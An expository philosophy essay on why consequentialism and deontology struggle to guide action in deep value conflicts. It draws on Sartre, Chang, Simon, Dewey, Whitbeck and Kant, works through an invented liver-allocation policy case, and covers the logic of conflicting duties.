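# Consequentialism, deontology and deep value conflict: why both struggle to guide action, and the responses available

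## What a deep value conflict is

A deep value conflict is a choice in which values favour different options and no accepted weighting or ranking of those values settles the choice. Moral philosophers study such conflicts partly for their own sake and partly to test moral theories, since a theory of right action should be of some use to someone who has to act. One of their most cited examples comes from the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre's *Existentialism is a Humanism* (1946), the text of a 1945 lecture.

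A student came to Sartre for advice. His elder brother had been killed in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted to avenge him. His father leaned towards collaboration and was quarrelling with his mother, who lived alone with her surviving son and had no other consolation. The student could go to England and join the Free French Forces, or he could stay and help his mother to live. Staying was sure to help her, while leaving might help nobody, because he might wait indefinitely in a Spanish camp on the way or end up filling in forms in an office. But if he left, he would be serving the cause of a whole nation rather than one person.

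Sartre argued that nothing the student might consult could settle his choice. The command to love one's neighbour does not specify whether the neighbour is the mother or the patriot. Kant's principle that one must treat people as ends and never as means does not decide the matter either. If the student stays, he treats his mother as an end but risks using the men who fight on his behalf, and if he leaves, he risks the reverse. The student proposed to go by the strength of his feeling, but Sartre answered that only the act of staying would show how strong the feeling was, so the student could not use it to decide beforehand. Asking an adviser still leaves him to choose the adviser, and anyone who picks a priest of the resistance over a collaborationist one knows roughly what he will hear. Sartre's only advice was "You are free, therefore choose."

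Sartre drew a larger conclusion from the student's case than it supports. He denied that any values exist before we choose them, and Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, takes him to mean that the student has no reasons for going one way or the other. But as Sartre tells it, the student is troubled because he has good reasons for both, so one can accept the example without accepting Sartre's existentialism.

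### Missing facts, weak wills and easy conflicts

Thomas Nagel's *The Fragmentation of Value* (1977) describes what he calls practical conflict, in which a person may know the outcomes of a choice, or at least their probabilities, and see all the pros and cons, but still be unable to bring them together in one judgement. They may not even be able to judge that the two sides balance, because, in Nagel's words, "an even balance requires comparable quantities". He distinguishes this from the difficulty of choosing between chemotherapy and surgery when nobody knows which will work better. Many decisions are like that one, hard only because somebody lacks information.

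Sartre's student is not a clear case of this, because Sartre made him unsure what his choice would achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* reports that some philosophers attribute the whole difficulty to this uncertainty. They think the student ought to fight if he were sure to make a difference to the war, and stay if he were sure to make almost none. Others think the two obligations are equally weighty whatever the odds, and the example cannot settle the disagreement. Chang looks instead for choices in which the chooser is the authority on the only thing that matters. Suppose a patient must have either severe pain for a week or a moderate headache for a year, and the only question is which the patient finds less painful. The patient may reasonably judge that neither is less painful, and also that they are not equally painful. A sceptic could reply that nobody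 knows in advance what a year of headaches is like. Chang's example of choosing between a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie is less open to this objection, because the diner has already tasted both.

A deep value conflict also differs from weakness of will. A weak-willed person judges one option better but fails to take it, whereas Sartre's student has not judged either option better. Chang observes that cutting off one's own arm to save one's life is terrible, but the difficulty is psychological and leaves no doubt about which option is best.

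Other conflicts are not deep because an accepted weighting settles them at once. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus defines justice as telling the truth and paying one's debts, and Socrates asks whether a man should return a weapon he borrowed from a friend who has since gone mad. Repaying the debt conflicts with protecting people from harm, but hardly anyone doubts that protection comes first, and the man can return the weapon later. A conflict can be deep even if a correct weighting exists, because people may not have found it or agreed on it. The claim that no correct weighting exists is stronger and needs its own argument.

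### Consequentialism and deontology

Consequentialism is the family of views on which the rightness of an act depends on how good its outcome is compared with the alternatives. Its best-known form is the classic utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. They held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself, and that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater net total of good, counting everyone, than any other act open to the agent. Acting on that standard means optimising, or choosing an option at least as good as every alternative. Many later consequentialists recognise further goods, such as knowledge, friendship, freedom and fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, they must then rank or weigh each value against the others, which is often difficult.

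Deontology is the family of views on which duties require some acts and forbid others, and these duties do not reduce to producing the best outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) uses the stock example of a surgeon who has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. If killing the healthy patient has no other relevant effects, consequentialism seems to require it. Deontologists of the most familiar kind hold that the surgeon may not do it, however much good would result, even to prevent other people from committing several similar killings. For them, a choice is right because it conforms to a moral norm, an idea traditionally expressed by saying that the Right has priority over the Good. They usually also permit people to pursue their own projects even when something else would do more good.

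### A case with numbers

Unlike Sartre's case, the following one includes figures to calculate with. Both the case and the figures are invented. A public agency that allocates donated livers must choose between two policies. Policy A saves 100 lives a year, but the share of waiting patients who receive a liver is 12 percentage points higher in the best-served region than in the worst-served. Policy B saves 96 lives a year, and this gap in access is 4 points. The agency knows these figures for certain, and the policies do not differ in any other way that matters.

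Policy A saves four more lives than policy B, while policy B leaves a gap eight points smaller. A trade-off rate would settle the choice by fixing how much of one value makes up for losing a unit of the other. If closing the gap by one point is worth *r* lives, A's advantage over B, in lives, is 4 − 8*r*. A is therefore better if *r* is below one half, B is better if it is above, and they tie at exactly one half. An order of importance between the values would also settle the choice. Under lexical priority, any gain in the higher value outweighs every possible gain in the lower, so an agency that puts lives first adopts A and one that puts equal access first adopts B. This agency's conflict is deep because the people concerned accept no particular value of *r* and no such order.

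The agency can measure both lives and percentage points perfectly well and still lack a scale of overall merit that covers both. An ordinal scale ranks things from better to worse, while a cardinal scale also gives the size of the difference. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, explains cardinal scales with a thermometer and a yardstick. Boiling water is 180 degrees Fahrenheit hotter than ice, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero on that scale has no special meaning. A two-foot stick is both a foot longer than a one-foot stick and twice as long. Lives and percentage points are like lengths in that both their differences and their ratios are meaningful.

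The lack of such a scale does not rule out comparison either. As Chang put it in her introduction to the 1997 collection *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason*, one option can be morally better than another "without being better by 2.34 units". A ranking is enough to choose the better option.

### Incommensurable, incomparable, on a par

Philosophers have used "incommensurable" and "incomparable" in several conflicting ways. In their 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. They call two options incomparable when no positive value relation holds between them, so that one can say only how they are not related. If "better", "worse" and "equally good" were the only positive relations, the two terms would apply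 to the same cases. Chang argues that there is a fourth, which she calls being on a par. For example, she thinks that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative, and that their fields were too different for them to be equally creative, but that there is still something positive to say about how their creativity compares.

| How two options are related | Are they incommensurable? | Are they comparable? |
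|---|---|---|
| One is better than the other | No | Yes |
| They are equally good | No | Yes |
| They are on a par | Yes | Yes |
| They are incomparable | Yes | No |

Other writers define these terms differently. Joseph Raz treats "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms, while Chang uses "incommensurable" only for things that share no unit of measurement. In her sense, two things can be incommensurable even when one is plainly better, as when a lifetime's achievement contributes more to a person's well-being than a slice of pie.

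Every such comparison is made in some respect. Policy A is better than B in lives saved but worse in equality of access. When people disagree about whether the policies are comparable, they mean comparable in overall merit as ways of allocating livers.

Andersson and Hsieh use "incommensurability" for a relation between bearers of value, such as policies, careers or works of art, and on this usage having several values at stake does not by itself produce it. Suppose that in the liver case a policy C saves 60 lives and leaves a 3-point gap. C saves 36 fewer lives than B and leaves a gap only one point smaller, so hardly anyone would hesitate to prefer B. This comparison is easy even though it involves the same two values as the choice between A and B, and they still favour different options. Andersson and Hsieh also cite Chang's suggestion that even a single value, such as pleasure as Mill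 understood it, might yield incomparable options, because pleasures differ in quality as well as in amount.

### The small improvement argument

The agency might suspect that A and B are simply equal, in which case it could toss a coin. The standard argument against this is the small improvement argument, which Chang named. Raz applied it to a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. If the two careers were equal, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be. R. Duncan Luce published an earlier version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

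Suppose the agency discovers policy A+, which saves 101 lives a year with the same 12-point gap as A. The argument then runs:

1. Policy A is neither better nor worse than policy B.
2. Policy A+ is better than policy A.
3. Policy A+ is not better than policy B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good, and since neither is better, they are incommensurable.

The inference relies on the principle that if two things are equally good, anything better than one is also better than the other. A+ is better than A by one life, with no loss of access, so if A and B were equally good, A+ would also be better than B. By the third premise, it is not. The trade-off rate gives the same result. If A and B are equally good, *r* must be exactly one half. If A+ is not better than B, 5 − 8*r* must be zero or less, so *r* must be at least five eighths. No value of *r* meets both conditions.

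The argument depends most on its third premise, which is a judgement that people may not share. Someone who thinks that one more life a year is clearly enough to decide between the policies should reject the premise, and can still believe that A and B were equal. The premise is also plausible only for small improvements, since almost everyone would judge a policy that saved 150 lives with a 12-point gap to be better than B. Some philosophers reject the whole argument, for instance because they think the comparison is merely vague.

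### What guiding action demands

How badly a theory does in such a case depends on what we expect of it. According to *Moral Dilemmas*, a theory guides action if it sorts an agent's options into the forbidden, the permissible and the obligatory. It can fail by requiring two acts that the agent cannot both perform, or by giving no answer, which Thomas E. Hill Jr. calls a gap. A theory that permits several acts does not fail, because the agent may do any one of them.

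It is fair, then, to demand a verdict, or at least a shortlist with reasons, that the agent can reach in time. If the agency must choose between A, A+ and B, it can rule out A, because A+ saves one more life without reducing access. If the remaining two options are incommensurable, neither is at least as good as the other, so the agency cannot optimise. But both are unbeaten, meaning that no alternative is better, and the economist Amartya Sen counts choosing an unbeaten option as justified. He calls this maximisation, although people often use that word for optimising. The shortlist guides the agency to the extent that it includes reasons for ruling out the other options.

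Time matters because delay has consequences. Sartre insisted that not choosing is still a choice. The student stays with his mother while he hesitates, and the old policy still determines who gets a liver until the agency decides.

Consequentialists can answer part of this demand. Most of them, from Bentham onwards, have offered their principle as a criterion of what makes acts right, not as a calculation to perform before every decision. The *Consequentialism* entry compares this to golf, where physics governs the flight of the ball but players do not work out the physics of each shot. An agent may bring about better outcomes by following simple rules, so the fact that nobody can foresee every consequence of an act is no objection to consequentialism. But somebody still has to judge which rules lead to better outcomes, and for the liver agency that means judging whether 100 lives with a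 wide gap is a better outcome than 96 with a narrow one.

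## The argument that optimising and rule-following both need a well-defined problem

Ranking outcomes is only one of the things an agent has to do before optimising. The agent must also know which options are open and what each would bring about. Someone who follows rules has preparatory work of a similar kind. In a well-defined problem this work is over before the solving starts: people already know the options, the standard of success and the method of comparison. One argument holds that consequentialism and deontology both need problems of this kind, and that both therefore falter in deep value conflicts. It runs as follows:

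1. To optimise, an agent needs a list of options, a description of their outcomes and a ranking of those outcomes.
2. To follow rules, an agent needs an agreed description of the act, rules that apply to it and a way to tell which rule yields when two apply and the agent cannot obey both.
3. In a deep value conflict the agent has no accepted ranking of the outcomes and no accepted way to tell which rule yields. Often the agent also lacks a full list of options or an agreed description of the act.
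4. So in a deep value conflict the agent can neither optimise nor settle the choice by following rules.
5. Consequentialism guides action only by telling agents to optimise, and deontology only by telling them to follow rules.
6. Therefore neither theory guides action in a deep value conflict.

The liver agency knows what each of its two policies would achieve, so the only thing it lacks for optimising is a ranking of them. If it turns to rules instead, "save as many lives as you can" favours policy A, "give patients the same chance wherever they live" favours policy B, and the agency has no agreed way to decide which rule takes priority. Its officials may also disagree about how to describe adopting B. One might describe it as letting four people a year die who could have lived, and another as ceasing to favour patients for living in the right region. Different rules apply to the two descriptions.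 Lynch, Ashley and colleagues, in *Concepts, Structures, and Goals*, count a problem as ill-defined when an essential concept is underspecified or open-textured, so that the solver has to recharacterise the problem. "Favouring a region" is open-textured because no definition settles in advance every case it might cover.

The first two premises slightly overstate what an agent needs. An optimiser does not need a complete ranking if one option is at least as good as each of the others. If the agency found a policy that saved 110 lives and left a 2-point gap, it could adopt that policy without comparing A with B. Likewise, an agent who can obey every applicable rule need not know which rule would take priority in a conflict. The third premise follows almost directly from the definition of a deep value conflict. Most of the dispute is about the fifth premise, and about whether the missing ranking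 exists but is not accepted, or does not exist at all.

### Dewey's three factors

On 7 November 1930 the American philosopher John Dewey gave a lecture in Paris, "Three Independent Factors in Morals". Fesmire (2020), in *Dewey's Independent Factors in Moral Action*, reconstructs its argument from the published text, an unpublished typescript and a student's notes on a course Dewey taught in 1926.

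Dewey held that moral life has at least three factors. People have desires and aims, and they form the concept of the good by thinking about which aims are worth pursuing. They also make demands on one another because they live together, and the concepts of right and duty come from the demands that gain authority. Finally, they praise and blame one another, which gives rise to the concept of virtue. Dewey called these factors independent because nobody can derive one from another or fully translate one into another's terms.

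Dewey complained that moral theories make one factor central and treat the others as secondary. On such a theory, people hesitate only because they don't know the answer, which its single principle already determines. In the typescript he compared this to assuming that the answer exists "like the answer to a problem in a text on arithmetic". He thought the conflict was in the situation itself. A person has to "manage forces with no common denominator", and has to find a middle footing between the good and the right "without following any rule which may be posed in advance". An agent therefore cannot work out an optimum, because the forces share no common measure, and has no prior rule for deciding which consideration yields.

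Fesmire gives the example of a university department that has to divide up its work. It can often make its staff happier overall by accepting some unfairness, or it can insist on strict fairness and accept some unhappiness. Fesmire's *Ethics reconstructed* recounts Dewey's example of a citizen brought up to be loyal to her country, which is fighting a war that her religious convictions condemn. She has two duties and cannot perform both, whereas a bank clerk who thinks of embezzling is tempted to do wrong.

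However, the factors may still be comparable even if they have separate origins. Hunger and thirst have different causes, but a traveller in a desert can judge that water matters more than bread. Dewey also overstated his case when he wrote that genuine uncertainty is an essential trait of every moral situation. The case of Cephalus's borrowed weapon is a moral situation, and few people are uncertain about it. In the discussion after the lecture, Dewey admitted that he had exaggerated the differences among the three factors to make his point.

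A clash between two goods also fits his scheme poorly, because both belong to the same factor. The liver agency might regard saving lives and equalising access as both good aims. A 2001 argument by the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell applies more directly to this case. Chappell argued that incommensurable goods defeat a strategy of only promoting value. An agent with that strategy looks for the option that promotes the most value. If the only two options are incommensurable, no such option exists, and the agent needs some other way of responding to the goods at stake. A deontologist might propose respecting goods as well as promoting them, for instance by never attacking one for the sake of another. That would settle the case of the surgeon, where only one option involves killing somebody, but not the liver case, where neither policy attacks anyone and each gives up something valuable.

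### Ill-structured problems

Early research on artificial intelligence provides a more exact account of well-defined problems. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1973) asked whether computer programs would need new kinds of methods for problems without a clear structure. He listed six requirements that people had proposed for a well-structured problem and used designing a house as an example of a task that fails them. The table adds the liver agency for comparison.

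| Requirement | An architect designing a house | The liver agency |
|---|---|---|
| A definite test for any proposed solution, with a mechanical way to apply it | Missing at the start | Missing for overall merit |
| A way to represent the starting point, the goal and the states in between | Missing, since the possible structures and materials have no clear limit | Present, except for the goal |
| A way to represent the moves from one state to another | Missing | Present: adopt A or adopt B |
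| A place in that representation for anything the solver may learn | Missing, since new ideas keep turning up | Present, by stipulation |
| Accurate predictions of what each move will do in the real world | Missing: roofs leak and doors stick | Present, by stipulation |
| All of this with a practicable amount of computation and search | Missing | Present |

The architect's problem is ill-structured in nearly every way, but Simon explained how architects still finish houses. While designing a house, the architect remembers parts that need designing, such as the frame and the heating, and then the requirements for each part. The heating, for example, must keep the rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is 5 below zero outside. At any moment the architect is working on a small, well-structured problem, although the whole remains ill-structured and the list of small problems keeps changing. Simon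 concluded that programs could work in the same way and that there was no reason to expect them to need a new kind of method.

He also argued that very few real problems meet the six requirements. In chess the best move is well defined in principle, but finding it would take far too much computation, so a program looks for the move that scores highest on an approximate measure. Simon thought it hardly an exaggeration to say that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised. If he was right, needing a well-defined problem doesn't count especially against a moral theory, because chess players and engineers need one too and construct it as they go.

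But Simon's account has a gap where deep value conflicts arise. He quoted Sir Oswyn Murray's description of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. About fourteen departments worked on parts such as the guns, engines and armour, each with a fairly clear task. Towards the end they usually found that their requirements overlapped and they could not all have what they wanted, so they held round-table conferences and agreed on the compromises that would "least impair the value of the ship". People can make that judgement if they share a view of what a battleship is for. The liver agency could divide its work among surgeons, statisticians and lawyers, but they would still have no shared view of which compromise did least damage.

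### Wicked problems

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, attributed the difficulty to the variety of values in a society. They called the problems of social policy "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems that science had developed to deal with. Nobody can describe a wicked problem definitively. A pluralistic society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity, so planners cannot sensibly talk of an optimal solution unless they first restrict the problem severely. To restrict it, they must choose among values before they begin to calculate.

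Later writers apply the term "wicked problem" to climate change, immigration and pandemics. Pesch and van Uffelen (2024), in *Normative Paradigms and Interdisciplinary Research*, say that in wicked problems the science is uncertain and people disagree about what the problem is, how to evaluate measures against it and what to do. They argue that reasoning from ends to means cannot work on such problems, because people agree on neither, and that attempting it hides the disagreement behind what look like technical findings.

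Wicked problems and deep value conflicts overlap but are not the same. A deep value conflict can arise without scientific uncertainty, as it does for the liver agency, or within a single person, as it did for Sartre's student. This limits what the policy examples can prove. A government that fails to settle its response to a pandemic may be divided over values, but it may also not know how the disease spreads. Better forecasts would reduce that uncertainty without resolving the disagreement over values.

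### Moral problems as design problems

The philosopher Caroline Whitbeck brought this line of thought into ethics in a textbook for engineers, first published in 1998. In *Ethics as Design*, in the second edition, Whitbeck (2011) imagines an employee whose supervisor tells her to pour a regulated toxic substance down the drain. The employee can see straight away that the order is illegal and could injure people. That judgement is part of how she describes the situation, but she still has to work out what to do. Moral philosophers usually supply a short list of options and ask which is right, whereas people with actual moral problems have to devise the options as well as evaluate them.

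Whitbeck compares moral problems to engineering design problems, which rarely have a unique correct solution. Two designs may have different advantages, with neither clearly better. But she insists that "there are wrong answers even if there is not a unique right answer", and that some designs are better than others. In one of her cases, a town has money to improve only one of two road junctions. The rural junction has a few fatal accidents and the urban one has many minor ones. Whitbeck points out that signs would be cheaper and might improve both junctions. She adds that the town may not know what causes the urban accidents, and that a new layout would do little good if drunk drivers cause most of them.

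Whitbeck's cases support the part of the third premise about missing options. Van Amerongen (2004), in *The Moral Designer*, accepts this but argues that the cheap signs avoid the conflict without resolving it. Nobody has said how to balance minor accidents against fatal ones, and the question returns if there is not enough money for two sets of signs. Van Amerongen also objects that Whitbeck takes the values in her cases as given constraints, much as an engineer takes a safety requirement from a client, and does not explain how to justify them. Both criticisms seem right. A new option can spare the liver agency from choosing between A and B, but looking for one does not help the agency compare them if it finds nothing better.

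### Missing weights or no weights

The phrase "no accepted ranking" leaves open whether a correct ranking exists. On a weak reading of the argument, neither theory's core supplies the weights or priorities needed to resolve a deep conflict. A person can be a consequentialist without any view on how many lives a given gain in equal access is worth, or a deontologist without any view on which of two conflicting duties takes priority. On a strong reading, no correct weights or priorities exist.

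*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues for the strong reading. It criticises attempts to make AI systems act well by giving them a fixed statement of human values, whether as numerical weights or as written principles. Following the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri holds that "there is no right weighting to know", so any set of numbers would be arbitrary. Written principles do not solve the problem either, because an instruction to be both helpful and harmless states the conflict between the two without resolving it. A system might keep a list of options that no alternative beats on every value, but it must still act on one of them. Spizzirri thinks it would then have to use a hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily or ask a human.

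The paper takes its strong claim largely from Berlin and describes what follows if he is correct. The sources discussed so far add little support for it. Dewey's independent factors could have different origins and still have a correct ranking. Rittel and Webber's pluralistic society shows that people disagree, but the questions they disagree about could still have answers. The small improvement argument is better evidence because it starts from judgements about particular options, though its critics deny that those judgements reveal a real gap in the ranking. The weak reading is easier to establish, because it requires only that two people can both be consequentialists, or both be deontologists, and still disagree about the livers.

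### Criterion and decision procedure

One objection is to the fifth premise. If a theory offers only a criterion of right action, as most consequentialists say theirs does, then it is not a flaw in the theory that agents cannot use it as a decision procedure. The standard defence of this point is R. Eugene Bales's *Act-utilitarianism* (1971). Bales argues that a whole group of objections to act-utilitarianism, the view that each act is right or wrong according to its own consequences, fails because the critics do not distinguish an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for deciding what to do.

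Bales discusses three such objections. The simplest is that working out consequences takes time, so anyone who stops to compare the merits of rescuing and not rescuing a drowning man has in effect chosen not to rescue him. Another is that an agent who must calculate before every act faces an infinite regress, because calculating is itself an act, and the agent must first calculate whether to do it. The third concerns what would happen if everyone reasoned as an act utilitarian would. In Richard Brandt's example, a Frenchman is living in wartime England, where the government has asked people to save fuel by heating their rooms to no more than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He reasons that most of the English will comply, so he may as well heat his own room to 70.

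Bales claims only that difficulties in applying act utilitarianism do not refute it as an account of rightness, not that it is true or easy to apply. This is a good reply to the first two objections. A rescue can be the right act even if calculating whether to attempt it would be a mistake. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, associates the same division between criterion and procedure with R. M. Hare and Peter Railton, who developed it into indirect utilitarianism. Deontologists can also use this division, since a principle may correctly state what makes an act wrong even when people struggle to apply it.

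The distinction helps much less with a deep value conflict. In the case of the drowning man, the criterion determines which act is best, and the agent only lacks the time to work it out. On the strong reading of the argument, the criterion does not determine a best act in a deep value conflict. As Bales states it, an act is right if and only if it contributes no less to good states of affairs than any alternative would. If lives and equal access have no common measure, there is no total contribution to compare. Someone could read "no less" loosely, so that both policies count as right because neither is worse than the other, but the criterion would then require only that the agency choose an option that no alternative beats, which is less than optimising.

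On the weak reading, the distinction does protect the theory. If a correct weighting exists but nobody knows it, one of the policies may well be right, but the agency cannot tell which and still has no guidance. A rule of thumb can plausibly replace calculation about promises because people have seen what happens when others break them. Experience cannot test a rule of thumb for weighing lives against access in the same way. Even if the agency ran policy A for twenty years and recorded every death and every regional difference, it would still need the weighting to say whether the results were good.

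### Adding the missing element

A consequentialist might accept all this and adopt a trade-off rate, and a deontologist might adopt an order of precedence among duties. Both theories allow this, and some versions already include the rate or ordering needed. Classic utilitarians recognise only one basic value, so for them the liver agency faces a difficult question about pleasure and pain, not a conflict between basic values. To refute them, a defender of the argument has to show that they are wrong to recognise only one value, and it is not enough to point out that other people recognise more.

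For everybody else, the addition largely determines which option to choose. In the liver case, a rate slightly below half a life per point favours policy A, and one slightly above it favours B. A consequentialist can accept either rate, so the reason for preferring one has to come from somewhere other than the instruction to choose the best outcome. The same is true of deontologists, who can rank rescue above equal treatment or below it.

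An agency could also set the rate by a vote. Pesch and van Uffelen point out that under majority rule a policy wins whatever its content, and that the procedure settles a dispute only among people who accept its legitimacy, which some people have always refused to do. A vote may still be the fairest way for a public agency to proceed, and it would give the officials a rate they could act on and defend to patients. But it would not show that the rate was correct, and a consequentialist who thinks rightness depends on how good outcomes really are would still want to know whether it was.

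So either theory can add the missing element if there is some justification for it. The three standard proposals, each of which needs its own defence, are a single scale for all values, a strict order of priority and a set of basic duties weighed by judgement.

### What every method must hold fixed

The argument can also seem to prove too much. If a method fails whenever it relies on something it has not established, then the alternatives that the argument's advocates often recommend, practical wisdom or some process of inquiry, fail too. A wise person must also take something for granted, if only a description of the situation and some idea of what matters in it. Whitbeck's engineer starts from given requirements, and Dewey's conscientious person has to recognise when the middle footing has been found. Van Amerongen asks whether Whitbeck's approach guides anyone, given that it does not explain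 what justifies one course of action over another, and the same question applies to any appeal to wisdom.

The best reply is to concede the point and ask how long each part of the problem has to stay fixed. Simon's architect treats the floor plan as settled while working on the heating, and reopens it if the pipes will not fit. Dewey thought that people revise their ends in a similar way as they learn what pursuing them involves. Spizzirri limits the complaint about artificial intelligence to cases where a statement of values stops changing in response to what it governs. Only then does the trap in the paper's title arise, and Spizzirri accepts that every moral framework and every human mind works with some statement of values.

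This reply saves the argument by narrowing it. Consequentialists can revise their trade-off rates and deontologists their rules, and many do, so the argument now applies only to those who think a theory should settle the weights and priorities before a case arises and then apply them mechanically. Even so, revision does not guarantee an answer. The agency might reconsider its values every year and still be unable to say whether policy A's saving more lives matters more than policy B's being fairer between regions.

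### How much of the argument survives

None of the three objections defeats the weak reading. In a deep value conflict, "bring about the best outcome" and "do your duty" both depend on a ranking or an order of precedence that they do not provide. The bare forms of consequentialism and deontology are therefore incomplete as guides, but this is no reason to think either is false. It is also no reason to favour practical wisdom over them, since a wise person also needs some basis for preferring one policy to the other.

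The stronger conclusion, that no version of either theory could ever guide the choice, requires two further claims. The first is that no correct weighting or priority exists, which the small improvement argument supports but does not prove. The second is that a theory guides an agent only if it singles out one option or several equally good ones, which is too strict if a shortlist with reasons counts as guidance.

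## Whether duties can really conflict

A deontologist may object that the argument depends on an impossible situation, in which an agent has two duties and cannot perform both. Immanuel Kant denied that duties can conflict in this way in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). If he was right, nobody ever has to choose between conflicting duties, because one of them is not actually a duty.

### Kant on colliding duties

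Kant argued from the concept of duty that duties cannot conflict. He thought a duty is a practically necessary act, one that a rational agent must do whatever else the agent wants. Two opposed rules cannot both be necessary at the same time. If following one is a duty, following the other is "not a duty, but even contrary to duty", in the translation quoted in Cato Unbound's *Kant vs. White on Conflicts of Duty* (2016).

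Kant accepted that grounds of obligation can conflict in hard cases. When they do, the stronger ground prevails, and the other is not sufficient to put the agent under an obligation. Kant was careful not to say that the stronger obligation prevails, since that would imply that the weaker one was an obligation too. For the liver agency, the number of lives saved and the equality of access are both grounds, but the agency has only one duty. Kant's rule does not help it find out which ground is stronger. Timmermann (2013), in *Kantian Dilemmas?*, agrees that Kant left no room for genuine dilemmas, but admits that it is difficult to determine in theory what makes one ground stronger than another.

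Kant's division between perfect and imperfect duties seems to fill part of this gap. A perfect duty, such as the duty not to kill, leaves the agent no latitude in how to fulfil it. An imperfect duty requires the agent to adopt an end, such as helping others, but leaves some latitude about when and how far to pursue it. Someone who keeps a promise instead of helping a stranger has not given up the end of helping people, so the two duties need not conflict. *Can Kant tell us what to do?* (2023) describes it as the received view that perfect duties have absolute priority over imperfect ones.

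That article disputes the received view, using the case of a runaway trolley that will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards a smaller number. On one Kantian view, the perfect duty not to kill has priority over the imperfect duty to rescue, so nobody may divert the trolley. David Cummiskey argues, also from Kant's premises, that furthering the existence of rational beings can require sacrificing a few to save more. The article rejects both answers. It argues that latitude applies to how far people succeed in achieving an end, and that the duty to pursue the end never lapses. It concludes that the only acceptable principle is to strive to save everyone, and that a Kantian cannot say what this involves without knowing more about the circumstances.

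The division does not help when both duties are of the same kind. Suikkanen, in *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, gives the example of David, who has promised to call both his wife and a friend at exactly five o'clock. Neither promise allows any latitude. David's forgetfulness caused the conflict, and philosophers since Aquinas have often set aside conflicts that agents bring on themselves. But a careful person's promises can also clash, if a cancelled train makes two well-spaced appointments overlap. The liver agency's duties, by contrast, are both to pursue ends, saving lives and equalising access, and the division does not rank one end above the other.

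### How two duties produce a contradiction

Later philosophers tried to prove by logic that duties cannot conflict. This takes some work, because there is no contradiction in saying that I ought to do *a* and ought to do *b*, even if I cannot do both. What contradicts "I ought to do *a*" is "it is not the case that I ought to do *a*". As McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, shows, a contradiction appears only with the help of two general principles, which are steps 4 and 5 here:

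1. I ought to do *a*.
2. I ought to do *b*.
3. I cannot do both *a* and *b*.
4. If I ought to do *a* and ought to do *b*, then I ought to do both (the agglomeration principle).
5. If I ought to do something, then I can do it ("ought" implies "can").
6. So I ought to do both *a* and *b* (from 1, 2 and 4).
7. So I can do both *a* and *b* (from 5 and 6), which contradicts step 3.

Step 3 is a fact about the situation, so the dispute is about the other steps. Kant and McConnell deny that steps 1 and 2 are ever both true in such a situation. The British philosopher Bernard Williams, who named the agglomeration principle in 1965, rejected step 4, as did Bas van Fraassen. On their view, I ought to do each of the two things but have no duty to do both. E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg rejected step 5. They hold that I can have a duty to do both even though I am unable to.

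Williams's main example was Agamemnon, the Greek commander in Aeschylus's play, who must either sacrifice his daughter to appease a goddess or fail his troops. Some philosophers say that Agamemnon cannot have been obliged both to kill her and not to, because "ought" implies "can". Williams objected, as Fives (2024) explains, that this principle rules out the conflict only if they also assume agglomeration.

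Agglomeration is plausible but not obviously true. In a survey also called *Moral Dilemmas*, Shyam Nair supports it with the case of Smith. The law requires Smith either to fight or to perform some other public service, and his religion forbids him to fight. It seems to follow that he ought to perform the other service, and the natural way to reach that conclusion is to combine his two duties first. But not everything we say in favour of separate acts applies to doing them together. Each of two medicines may be good for a patient even though taking both would be fatal.

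Giving up "ought" implies "can" causes more problems. Advice that nobody could follow, such as telling someone to draw a square circle, would then make sense. Nair also shows that anyone who keeps agglomeration and accepts conflicting duties must change another part of the logic too. Suppose that whenever I ought to do something, I also ought to do whatever it entails. In standard logic an impossibility entails everything, so a duty to do two incompatible things would imply a duty to do anything at all, including burning down the house.

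Those who reject agglomeration still face another argument against conflicting duties. It assumes that no act is both required and forbidden, and that if I ought to do something, I ought to do whatever doing it necessarily involves. If I ought to do *a* and ought to do *b*, but cannot do both, then doing *b* involves not doing *a*, so I ought not to do *a*. That makes *a* both required and forbidden, which contradicts the first assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these assumptions as harder to deny than agglomeration or "ought" implies "can". Even Lemmon, who believed in dilemmas, thought that a logic of duty without the first assumption would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

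Defenders of dilemmas usually deny the second assumption instead. The Good Samaritan paradox gives them an independent reason to doubt it. Helping a robbery victim entails that he was robbed, but a duty to help him does not mean that he ought to have been robbed. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, finds the principles behind both proofs attractive but concludes that they cannot settle the question. Each side can be consistent by rejecting something the other assumes, so the case for or against dilemmas has to come from morality itself.

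### Residue, bad luck and Sophie's Choice

In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), Williams pointed out that if I break one of two conflicting obligations, it may continue to trouble me, even when I think I acted for the best. By contrast, when two of my beliefs conflict and I conclude that one is false, I have no reason to go on holding it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he held that reason requires us to think that conflicts of belief can ultimately be eliminated, but does not require us to think this of ethical conflicts.

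Moral residue is the regret, apology or compensation that still seems called for after someone has made the best available choice. Defenders of dilemmas use it as evidence that duties can really conflict. They argue that Agamemnon will rightly feel guilty whichever way he decides, and that guilt is appropriate only when a person has done something wrong. They conclude that he does wrong either way, so both of his duties were real.

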